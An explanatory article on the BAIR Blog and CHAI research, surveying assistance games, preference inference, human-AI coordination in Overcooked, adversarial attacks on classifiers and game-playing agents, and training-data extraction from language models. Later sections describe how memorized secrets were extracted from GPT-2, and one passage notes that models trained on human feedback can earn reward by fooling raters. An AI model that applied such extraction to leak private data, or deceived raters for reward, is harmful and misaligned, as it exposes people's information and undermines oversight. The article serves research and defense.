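# The BAIR Blog: Berkeley AI Research's public outlet and its posts on AI safety

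## What is the BAIR Blog, and how is it run?

The BAIR Blog is the research blog of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) lab at the University of California, Berkeley. It started in July 2017, and the lab's researchers use it to explain their work to a wider audience than their papers reach. Much of that work concerns robots and machine learning in general, but some posts deal with AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm their designers didn't intend.

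Several of the safety posts came from people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a separate research center headquartered at Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, founded it with a group of academics in 2016. *Progress Report 2020* (Russell, 2020) describes its aim as turning AI research toward "provably beneficial" systems, which people can still control even when the systems make decisions as well as or better than humans. By then CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, a staff of 5, and branches at Michigan and Cornell. Most of its funding came from gifts.

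The two organizations share people. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist, co-directs BAIR and is also on CHAI's faculty, so a student could easily work on a CHAI project and write about it for the BAIR Blog. CHAI's researchers could also post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for discussing technical research on AI alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

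### Rewards, and how to infer them

Three terms run through the safety posts, and a robot that loads a dishwasher can illustrate all of them.

Suppose the robot's designers give it one point for every dirty dish it puts in the rack and take away ten for every dish it breaks. That scoring rule is its **reward function**. The robot starts out clumsy. It tries things, sees what they score, and gradually shifts toward the movements that score well. This is **reinforcement learning**: training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the usual notation, the robot looks for a policy (a rule for choosing its next action) that makes the expected value of

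r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Now the owner buys a hand-painted bowl. The dishwasher will strip the paint, but the designers never thought of paint, so the scoring rule doesn't account for it. The robot loads the bowl and gets its point. The robot learned correctly, but its reward function leaves out something the owner cares about, so more training would only make it ruin bowls faster.

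**Inverse reinforcement learning** runs the problem backward. The robot watches the owner and works out which reward function would make sense of her behavior. It sees her wash the painted bowl by hand although the machine stands open beside her. Say it considers two possibilities equally likely at first: she values the paint, or she does not. If she values it, she washes the bowl by hand on 90% of evenings. If she does not, she does so on 10%. Bayes' rule tells the robot how to update:

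P(reward function | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | reward function) × P(reward function)

One evening of hand-washing moves the odds to nine to one in favor of the paint. After three such evenings, if each is independent, the odds are 729 to one.

However, these odds compare only the explanations on the robot's list. Perhaps the bowl is too big for the rack. An owner with that problem would behave the same way, so the robot could not separate the two explanations by watching her with this one bowl, however many evenings it watched. It would have to see what she does with a large plain bowl or a small painted one. Inferring goals from behavior therefore requires assumptions about which goals a person might have and how reliably she acts on them.

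CHAI built its program around this difficulty. In what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, designers give a machine a fixed and fully known objective. CHAI instead proposes machines that help people get the future they prefer. Such a machine is explicitly uncertain about what that future is and treats human behavior as evidence. This uncertainty gives a dishwasher robot, for example, a reason to ask before it loads the bowl.

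### How a post comes about

The most detailed account of how the blog works, outside the blog itself, comes from Daniel Seita, who looked after it as a Berkeley PhD student in robotics. In *My Third Berkeley AI Research Blog Post* (2020), published on his personal site, he wrote that he frequently emailed BAIR's students and postdocs to ask for posts, and that he emailed women slightly more often to balance the authorship a little.

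Seita (2024), in *Daniel Seita CV*, lists himself as the blog's primary maintainer from 2017 to 2021, "responsible for advertising and soliciting posts". He puts the role under university and department service, next to helping faculty with PhD applications. It seems to have been volunteer work, though neither the CV nor his 2020 piece calls it voluntary or mentions pay. In the 2020 piece, he admitted that he probably spent more time blogging than a typical PhD student should, and hoped that someone would "magically appear out of thin air" to take over before he graduated.

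Researchers wrote the posts about their own work. Seita, the maintainer, had contributed three by May 2020, each with co-authors, and reported that all of them took significant effort. The third brought together four papers on teaching robots to handle fabric, two from Abbeel's lab and two from that of Ken Goldberg, another Berkeley roboticist. The labs had not formally collaborated. Seita had put his own fabric-smoothing paper online in September, and a few days later he watched a colleague present essentially the same results. The joint post grouped the work by method, so newcomers could see several approaches to the same problem without having to find the connection themselves.

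This process differs a good deal from peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a paper to reviewers whom the authors do not choose, and those reviewers can demand changes or reject the paper. Seita describes a maintainer who asks for posts and authors who supply them, but he mentions no review of drafts. Someone may have read the drafts before publication, since Seita was writing a light piece for his own readers and not a handbook, but his account gives no reason to assume that outsiders had checked a post.

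The Stanford AI Lab publishes more detail about how its equivalent blog is run. The blog names a faculty advisor and an editorial board. Its contributor guidelines require that a post cover recent work with a Stanford AI Lab faculty member or affiliate among the co-authors. The underlying paper must either have been accepted by a journal or conference, or be publicly available and approved by the lead researcher or by a blog editor who has reviewed it. Even under these rules, the check is mainly on the paper rather than the post. No comparable public rules for the BAIR Blog have been found.

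Many BAIR posts are based on a reviewed paper, which makes them somewhat more reliable. But the reviewers approve only the paper's claims, as worded and with their caveats. A blog post written afterward can drop a caveat or add a broader claim without the reviewers seeing it. The following sections therefore use the underlying papers to describe the blog's posts.

It is unclear who has run the blog since Seita, and no known independent source names a later editor. Seita, now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California, lists his maintainer role on his personal website as "2017+", which probably marks only the year he began. His CV lists the role as ending in 2021, the year he received his doctorate.

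Evidence of recent activity is nearly as thin. 4o4-ai's *gradient based planning for world models at longer horizons*, an anonymous and undated summary, mentions a blog post by BAIR researchers on GRASP, a method that helps a machine plan many steps ahead. The research dates from February 2026, so the post probably appeared within some months of then. This secondhand mention of a single post suggests the blog was still active in 2026, but doesn't show how often it publishes. No independent evidence of activity in 2025 has surfaced.

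### Who read it

Seita's 2020 piece also gives the only available readership figures, which are from the spring of that year.

The mailing list had 5,878 subscribers in April 2020. Another 536 people had signed up at some point and then left. When an email announced a new post, about 41.0% of subscribers opened it, and 6.8% of those went on to click the link. Multiplied out, 5,878 × 0.41 × 0.068 comes to about 164 people per mailing. (Seita's wording makes the 6.8% a share of those who opened the email. Mailing software sometimes reports clicks as a share of everyone on the list, and on that reading the figure would be about 400.)

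Either number is small compared with the traffic to the posts. Seita's first two, from August 2017 and October 2018, had each collected about 10,000 page views, roughly sixty times what one mailing brought in by 2020. The comparison is loose because page views build up over years, one person can account for several, and the list was presumably shorter when those posts went out. But the gap is wide enough to conclude that most visits came another way, such as through search engines or links from other sites. Seita called 10,000 "respectable", and his two posts were some way down the ranking.

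The most popular post, by a wide margin, was about meta-learning and was written by Chelsea Finn, then a Berkeley student. Meta-learning means training a system across many tasks so that it picks up a new one quickly, and Finn's algorithm, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, had become very popular among researchers. Most of the other leading posts were about reinforcement learning, a Berkeley specialty. So at least up to 2020, safety posts on the BAIR Blog reached readers who had mostly come to read about making machines learn better.

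Those people were concentrated in the United States, with India and China a distant second and third. Google's analytics software estimated that 85% of them were men. Seita believed that each post got more attention than the average research paper. That is plausible, but he gave no figures for papers for comparison.

### One paper, two audiences

The BAIR Blog and the Alignment Forum gave CHAI researchers different audiences, each useful in a way the other could not be. Rohin Shah, then a CHAI graduate student, used both.

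In February 2019, Rohin Shah published "Learning Preferences by Looking at the World" on the BAIR Blog. The post presented a paper on how a machine might infer people's preferences from the state they have left their surroundings in. He then published an article with the same title on the Alignment Forum. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019), the forum version covered the paper's details and background in more depth.

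He did something similar that autumn. CHAI's *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"* (2019) announced a BAIR Blog post by Shah and Carroll, then an intern at the center. The research behind it used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked to study how well AI systems cooperate with people. Shah wrote a separate commentary for the forum. This time he assumed that his readers had already read the blog post, so he skipped the explanation and discussed how the research related to alignment, which the post had not covered.

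His answers were tentative, and he told readers to regard them as justifications thought up after the research was done. One was that a machine that helps a person has to coordinate with her as well as learn her goals, so work on coordination would be necessary if CHAI's general approach turned out to be right. He thought the approach was reasonably likely to be right, but didn't expect it to solve everything.

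Readers could also challenge posts on the forum. One asked whether a good enough system could skip learning about humans and just adapt to whatever partner it met. Shah replied that the wider the range of partners a system must work with, the worse it can coordinate with any of them. For example, two people who must both say "heads" or both say "tails" without conferring will probably succeed, but neither could reliably coordinate with an arbitrary partner.

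In the same commentary, Shah explained why the team had put so much effort into the public release. He and Carroll (mostly Carroll, by his account) had cleaned up the code so that others could use it easily, made good figures and written a careful blog post. They wanted other machine learning researchers to make progress on the problem, and Shah's best guess was that this would be the project's main contribution to safety. He expected researchers to run into such problems eventually and fix them, but thought it better for them to run into the problems early. He added that he would not be very surprised if people used the Overcooked environment for some other purpose.

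This fits CHAI's broader approach to its papers. Russell wrote in 2020 that the center had aimed most of them at the most selective mainstream conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, because its ideas had to become normal there and not stay inside a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". The Overcooked paper went to one of these conferences, NeurIPS. Russell was describing a policy for papers, so it is an inference that CHAI saw the BAIR Blog the same way. Shah's explanation supports that inference for one release. It is unclear whether other CHAI authors had the same motive or just answered one of Seita's emails.

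## What did its posts contribute to teaching machines what people want?

Rohin Shah's two posts address two halves of one problem. The post on inferring preferences from a person's surroundings is about how an assistant can find out what a person wants, and the post on playing Overcooked is about how it can work well alongside her in the meantime. Berkeley researchers had put both halves into a single framework in 2016, a year before the blog began.

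### One reward for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) started from two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The obvious one is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt her reward function as its own, and then try to get coffee for itself instead of for her.

Their solution was a game for two players, which researchers now usually call an **assistance game**. A human H and a robot R act in the same world, and at every step both receive the same reward:

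R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each value θ might have, and it updates those probabilities as it watches her. The robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, without being programmed or instructed to, because the pair earns more reward when the robot is better informed.

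The other flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a person demonstrates a task by doing it as well as possible, which can be a poor way to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this with an example in which each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

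Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples (worth 1.02) rather than one of each (worth 1.00). But a robot that assumes she is an expert working alone learns from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So she should make one of each, which loses her 0.02 in the demonstration but gains her 4.1 afterward.

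If she makes two staples, she gets 92(1 − θ) in total, counting the robot's 90. If she makes one of each, she gets 51 whatever θ is. The two totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, she should make one of each for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

A larger simulation gave the same result. The human steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others, and the robot then had to act on its own from a random starting point. In an expert demonstration, the human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. In an instructive one, the human also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots did better after the instructive demonstrations on all three of the paper's measures.

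### Teaching and reading between the lines

The theory in the 2016 paper assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies before the game starts. Real people don't get to do that with a robot. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the assumption with a model from psychology of how people teach. The human chooses her actions partly for what they will tell the robot, and the robot interprets them with that in mind. The probability that she takes a given action is

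P(aᴴ) ∝ exp(βQ)

where Q is the total reward the pair can expect after that action, including the benefit of a better-informed robot. β measures how reliably she picks the best option.

In their kitchen example, the human wants soup, but the robot at first thinks she wants salad, and she does not tell it otherwise. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that interprets her actions as if she thought it already knew the recipe fails to work out what she wants, but one that expects her to teach can infer that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

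With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the second kind of robot helped make the right dish 97% of the time, against 46% for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With a very erratic human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. All of these humans were simulated, so the figures measure the benefit of mutual understanding if people behave as the model predicts. People may also settle on different conventions. If a person has a blue button and a red one, pressing blue could mean "bring the blue object", but a person and robot who consistently took it to mean the red object would do equally well. Fisac and colleagues left open how a robot should tell which convention a person is using.

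### What an unbroken vase reveals

Both of these methods need a person to watch. Shah's February 2019 post is based on *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which examines what a robot can learn when it arrives after the person has finished. The researchers observed that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, someone has probably been walking around it.

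To turn this into a calculation, the robot considers every past that could have led to what it sees now. Write s₀ for the state it observes and τ for one possible history of the room, with a person called Alice acting in it. Then

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every τ that ends in s₀

The probability of each history is the probability of its starting point, times the probability of each action Alice took if θ is what she wants, times the probability that the world responded as it did. The algorithm starts from mild assumptions about which values are plausible and searches for the θ that best explains the observed state. It then adds the result to the reward the designers specified.

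Suppose Alice has two equally short routes to the door, and one goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, so the vase survives one trip with probability 1/2 and ten trips with probability 1/1,024. If she does care, it almost always survives. So the longer she has lived there with the vase intact, the stronger the evidence that she cares about it.

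Shah and colleagues tried the method in small grid worlds and compared it with two simpler safeguards. One penalizes any change to the robot's surroundings. The other penalizes actions that make some states unreachable, such as permanently breaking something.

In the basic vase test, Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot infers that broken vases are bad and walks around it. Both safeguards also keep the robot from breaking the vase, so the test doesn't show that the new method is needed.

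In the apple test, the designers specify no reward, and the robot finds two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It knows the basket was empty when Alice started, so it infers that she wants apples there and picks more. Robots with either safeguard pick no apples.

In the battery test, a toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries, and now one is gone and the train is running. The robot infers that she wants the train to run, so it uses the last battery even when its instructions mention only the purple door. It also infers that she dislikes batteries, because that would leave almost the same evidence as wanting the train to run. Both safeguards treat using up the battery as damage, so they let the train stop when the instructions mention only the door.

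The method fails the last test, in which the vase stands in the robot's path but far from any route Alice would have taken. She would not have broken it whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase is no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walks through it. Both safeguards do protect the vase in this test. The method fails only when the robot knows where Alice started. If the robot considers every starting point equally likely, some of Alice's possible routes pass through the vase, and the robot avoids it.

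These successes depended on the researchers giving the robot a complete model of how its world works and a handpicked list of features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. Shah has pointed out that an error in either could badly mislead the robot. For example, a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones, but does not know that dust settles by itself, would conclude that Alice wants her vases dusty. The method also assumes that one person produced everything the robot sees, whereas most real places reflect many people with different wishes.

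Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) removed some of that help in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. Listing every possible past works only in a tiny world, so they trained neural networks to run the simulation backward from the observed state and sample plausible pasts. Another network learned the features. They tested this on simulated bodies with realistic physics, including a two-legged "cheetah". From a single snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, the system learned to balance it fairly well, although the cheetah sometimes fell over.

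The results on running were less impressive. An expert program scored 13,361 at running backward. From one snapshot of that program, the full method scored 5,730, while a much simpler method that only tried to keep the body looking like the snapshot scored 12,443. Simulating the past did not help with running backward. But the simple method failed to keep a pendulum upright, scoring 6 from one snapshot against the full method's 303, and it did not come close to reproducing the cheetah's balancing skill.

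The system still needed a simulator and still assumed a single person. When the researchers returned to the vase room and the other grid worlds, they went back to handpicked features, because a network couldn't infer from a particular door's location that the location matters. All the snapshots came from trained software, so the study doesn't show that the method can infer what a real person wants from their room. That inference could fail, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of Bob, whose room may be a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The mess would then be weak evidence of how clean he wants the room.

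They present the method as a way to reduce the need for human feedback, not replace it. People can also teach a machine through demonstrations, by choosing between options, or by physically correcting a robot, which Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues studied in 2017. People have to spend time giving those signals, whereas a machine can observe the state of a room without their help.

### Why practicing alone makes a bad partner

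Shah's other post dealt with the second half of the problem, in which the machine already knows the goal and only has to cooperate. This might look easy, since programs had beaten human experts at games such as Go after training mostly by self-play (playing against copies of themselves).

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this success depends on competition. When one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play pushes an agent toward a strategy that prepares for the strongest possible reply. Such a strategy guarantees a minimum score against any opponent, and an opponent's mistakes can only raise the agent's score. In the paper's example, the agent takes a branch of the game that it expects to be worth 3 and gets 7 because the human blunders.

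An agent has no such guarantee when it cooperates. In the matching example, the agent heads for a branch worth 8 because it expects its partner to choose well, but she chooses badly and they get 1, the worst possible outcome.

To test the argument, the team built a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it for 20 points. The game had five kitchens, each difficult in a different way. In one, the cooks kept bumping into each other, and in another, neither could finish a dish alone.

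The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained a program to imitate human play using one half, and an agent then practiced with this imitator as its partner. They trained a second imitator on the other half and used it for testing, so that the agent would face a partner it hadn't practiced with.

Agents trained through self-play or in a small group scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the imitation human used for testing. The agent that had practiced with imitated people did much better with that partner. The self-play agents had picked up rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, they used only one and would wait for its soup while their partner filled the other.

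Sixty people then played with the agents online. The human-trained agent did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears in the main text. The researchers dropped 41 games, some because the recordings were broken and others because the players were mostly getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. When an appendix repeats the analysis with the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06), but the advantage over the group-trained agents remains significant.

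Carroll and colleagues considered whether practicing with an imitated human helped only because it put the agent in more varied situations, not because the imitation was human. They thought this unlikely, but two years later *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gave it strong support. The DeepMind team trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a finished version of each. A new agent then practiced with all 96. Its partners had different habits because they came from separate training runs, and the early versions were clumsy.

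In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soup than teams with an agent that had practiced with imitations of humans. Players also preferred it, though by a narrow margin. Without the clumsy early versions as practice partners, the agent's average deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7.

In both studies, self-play alone prepared agents poorly for working with people. The studies differ on whether fixing this requires human data. The later one is more convincing on that question because it was larger and each person tried every type of agent. But the comparison is imperfect, because Strouse and colleagues rebuilt the game themselves and their models of human players learned from a third less data per kitchen than the Berkeley ones.

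The DeepMind method also needs a known and fixed reward, which limits what it can show about helping people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with both onions and tomatoes. A human player dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by the DeepMind method ignores this and adds onions, making a mixed soup that matches no order. The agent had practiced with partners of every skill level, but all of them wanted the same thing.

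Shah had hoped that other researchers would use the game, and they did. *CooT* (2025) still used it for a study in which each participant played with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

### Are assistance games too hard to solve?

In 2019 Shah considered full assistance games extremely hard to solve, because a system would have to learn a person's preferences and learn to coordinate with her at the same time. He therefore recommended working on the parts separately.

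Six years later, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley combined them again in *AssistanceZero*. They built an assistant that helps a person construct a house in the block-building game Minecraft, although the assistant does not know what the house should look like. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed, much as Shah would have predicted. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the method, the assistant built only about 7% of the house.

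AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to plan. When paired with the team's best simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house, and the simulated human needed about 65 fewer actions than the 245 it took alone.

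It also helped real players, who needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating one. Players particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues want to train chatbots the same way. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people rate highly, so a model can earn reward by fooling them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person actually got what she wanted. The team hasn't yet shown this advantage in practice, because it has not tested a chatbot or compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human feedback.

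Researchers have begun adapting assistance games to language-model assistants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this for assistants that can ask the user what she means. In the tests, the assistant plans with a model of the user that is deliberately different from the simulated user. This is a fairer test than giving it a perfect model, since no real assistant has one.

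Shah's pessimism still holds for exact solutions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and improve as they go. Its efficient algorithms can approach 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which computer scientists widely assume to be false.

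Some special cases are easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. Its robots expect people to teach them, as in the soup example. Even when their model of a person is inaccurate, these robots respond more to her cues than robots that take her actions literally, which gives her more control over what happens.

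## What did its posts show about how trained systems fail?

A robot that works around people needs a model of how they behave, and no such model is complete. Several BAIR Blog posts drew on research into what happens when a person behaves in ways the model doesn't predict, or when someone deliberately tries to make a trained system fail.

### When a person does something unexpected

Suppose a small drone is crossing a room and predicts that a woman walking there will take the shortest route to the door. Instead, she steps around a coffee spill that the drone hasn't detected and into the drone's path. If the drone treats its forecast as certain, it will keep flying toward a spot it predicts will be empty.

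In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had the drone continually estimate how reliable its own model was. They used the formula from the soup example, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Here, Q is higher the shorter the woman's total route would be after a given step. They treated β as a measure of how well the model currently fits her, rather than how reliably she picks the best option. If she walks around a spill, she is being perfectly rational, but the model predicts her poorly because it leaves out the spill.

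In the tests, β ranged from 0.05 to 10. At β = 10, a step that makes the person's route one meter longer is only about 1/22,000 as likely as a direct step. At β = 0.05, it is 95% as likely, so one clear sidestep is strong evidence for a low β. After each step, the drone uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of about ten possible values of β.

As low values become more probable, the forecast spreads over more of the floor and the drone gives her more room. Older steps gradually count for less, so the forecast can narrow again once she walks as predicted. The drone rejects any point on its path where it estimates the chance of a collision to be above 1%, allowing for the furthest it could drift off course.

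The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone to compare the adaptive method with fixed values of 10 and 0.05. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. When people headed somewhere the drone had not considered, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

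The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, so the comparison leaves out how they and the drone might adjust to each other. The 1% limit applies only to the riskiest single moment of a flight, and the risk over the whole flight can be higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that this is optimistic and relied on constant replanning to correct it.

Robots using this approach also moved slowly and dealt with at most two people, according to Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their version samples many possible futures at once on a graphics processor and runs about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. Their robot moved safely among several people, but the method still needs a list of places the people might be going.

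### Stickers on a stop sign

The coffee spill misleads the drone by accident, whereas an **adversarial example** is an input someone has altered to make a model misread it. Early examples were mostly digital images with tiny changes to their pixels, and it was unclear whether such changes would still work on a real object viewed by a camera from different distances and angles.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, including Berkeley's Dawn Song, tested this on road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers looked like graffiti but were meant to make an image classifier classify the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

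The researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier misread it as intended in every photo. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the classifier misread it in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. It always read the sign correctly when there were no stickers. Stickers made for a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, worked in 80% of photos and 87.5% of frames.

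The study shows that designers should not count on distance, viewing angle or camera noise to spoil an attack, but it does not show that a driverless car would have driven past the sign. The researchers had built both classifiers and had full access to their inner workings, and they cropped each image by hand. When they cropped the images more randomly, the two classifiers labeled the sign as the intended speed limit only 70% and 60% of the time, although they mislabeled it in some way 90% and 100% of the time.

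### Winning by playing badly

An attacker who cannot alter what a system sees may still be able to act in front of it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues at Berkeley studied this with simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The runner had learned through self-play over hundreds of millions of time steps. The researchers stopped its training and used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it, with less than 3% as many steps.

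The new blocker dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position instead of learning to block, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, while a normal one won 47%.

Blockers that moved randomly or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so the adversarial blocker did not win just because it looked unfamiliar. The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but it beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time because the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw.

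The attack's success depended on the opponent and on the players' bodies. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent usually fell over trying to tackle it, but two others did better against it than against normal players. The adversary did much worse when the players had simpler, four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggested that a body with fewer joints gives an adversary fewer ways to confuse its opponent.

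The obvious defense is to retrain the runner against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both kinds of blocker reduced that problem, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary had, but they did it by tripping the runner rather than confusing it. Gleave and colleagues saw this as a hopeful sign that retraining protects against confusion, and that repeating it might protect against more kinds of attack.

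So self-play did not give the runner the protection it had seemed to offer in competitive games. The runner could compete with normal opponents, but other opponents could still exploit its strategy.

A general lack of skill might explain the runner's failure, but it cannot explain the losses of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. After the team blocked that trick, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The adversaries nevertheless lost to human amateurs. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and beat several superhuman programs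 with it, without a computer's help.

Go should be a comparatively easy game to defend. An attacker has few legal moves, and a novice can learn how to counter the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, and new adversaries beat all of them:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training. The program then never lost to the original adversary, but after more training the adversary won 92% of games.
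- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A new adversary beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender's training.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and the ring attack still worked.

The defenses made attacks harder, especially when the program searched for longer. When it searched 65,536 positions per move, KataGo's May 2024 version lost to its strongest adversary in 56% of games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that all the copies play badly.

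### Secrets in the training data

A system can also fail by revealing its training data, even when nobody is attacking it. **Memorization** occurs when a model retains specific training text that can later be recovered from it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number.

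Measuring memorization is harder than it looks. A model may consider a sentence likely because it is ordinary English, even if the sentence was never in the training data. The researchers therefore planted a random secret in the data, trained the model, and ranked the secret against all the others they could have planted, from most to least likely according to the model. They defined the secret's **exposure** as

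exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Suppose the secret is a six-digit code, so there are a million candidates. If the model ranks the true code first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. If the code ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. Someone who tried the codes in the model's order would find it on guess 1,000, whereas random guessing would take about 500,000 on average. If the code ranks last, its exposure is zero.

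Secrets with high exposure were at risk of being extracted. In tests with about a billion candidates, the researchers' search program always recovered the secret when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The researchers also trained models on emails from the energy company Enron that contained real credit card and social security numbers, and recovered three of the ten numbers they tested.

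Google used the same test on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and had learned from millions of users' messages. Even after a planted phrase appeared 10,000 times in the training data, its exposure was only about 10, far too low to recover it. The model showed no sign of memorizing very rare phrases. The amount of training data probably helped, since each planted phrase was only a small part of it.

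Standard ways of preventing a model from overtraining did not stop memorization, which began in the first few passes through the data. Deleting secrets before training helps, but a filter will miss some. Differential privacy was the defense that worked. It limits how much any one training example can change the model and adds random noise, which reduced a planted number's exposure from 31 to about 3 or less. However, training ran 10 to 100 times slower, and the best private model had about 10% higher error in predicting new text.

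Researchers still use this measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The measure can detect slight memorization even when the model never writes out the planted code.

### From phone numbers to whole novels

Planted secrets are artificial, so they don't show how much a large model retains from ordinary web pages. The research behind the BAIR post "Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?" examined this in GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 passages with the model and used several statistical tests to find ones it might have memorized. They chose 1,800 candidates and searched the web for exact matches. OpenAI then checked the candidates against the training data.

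The researchers confirmed that 604 of the candidate passages, about a third, were memorized. Their best combination of methods was right 67% of the time. These rates measure how well the researchers could spot memorized text, not how often GPT-2 produced it. The 604 passages make up 0.1% of everything it generated, but the true share of memorized text was probably higher because nobody checked most of the output.

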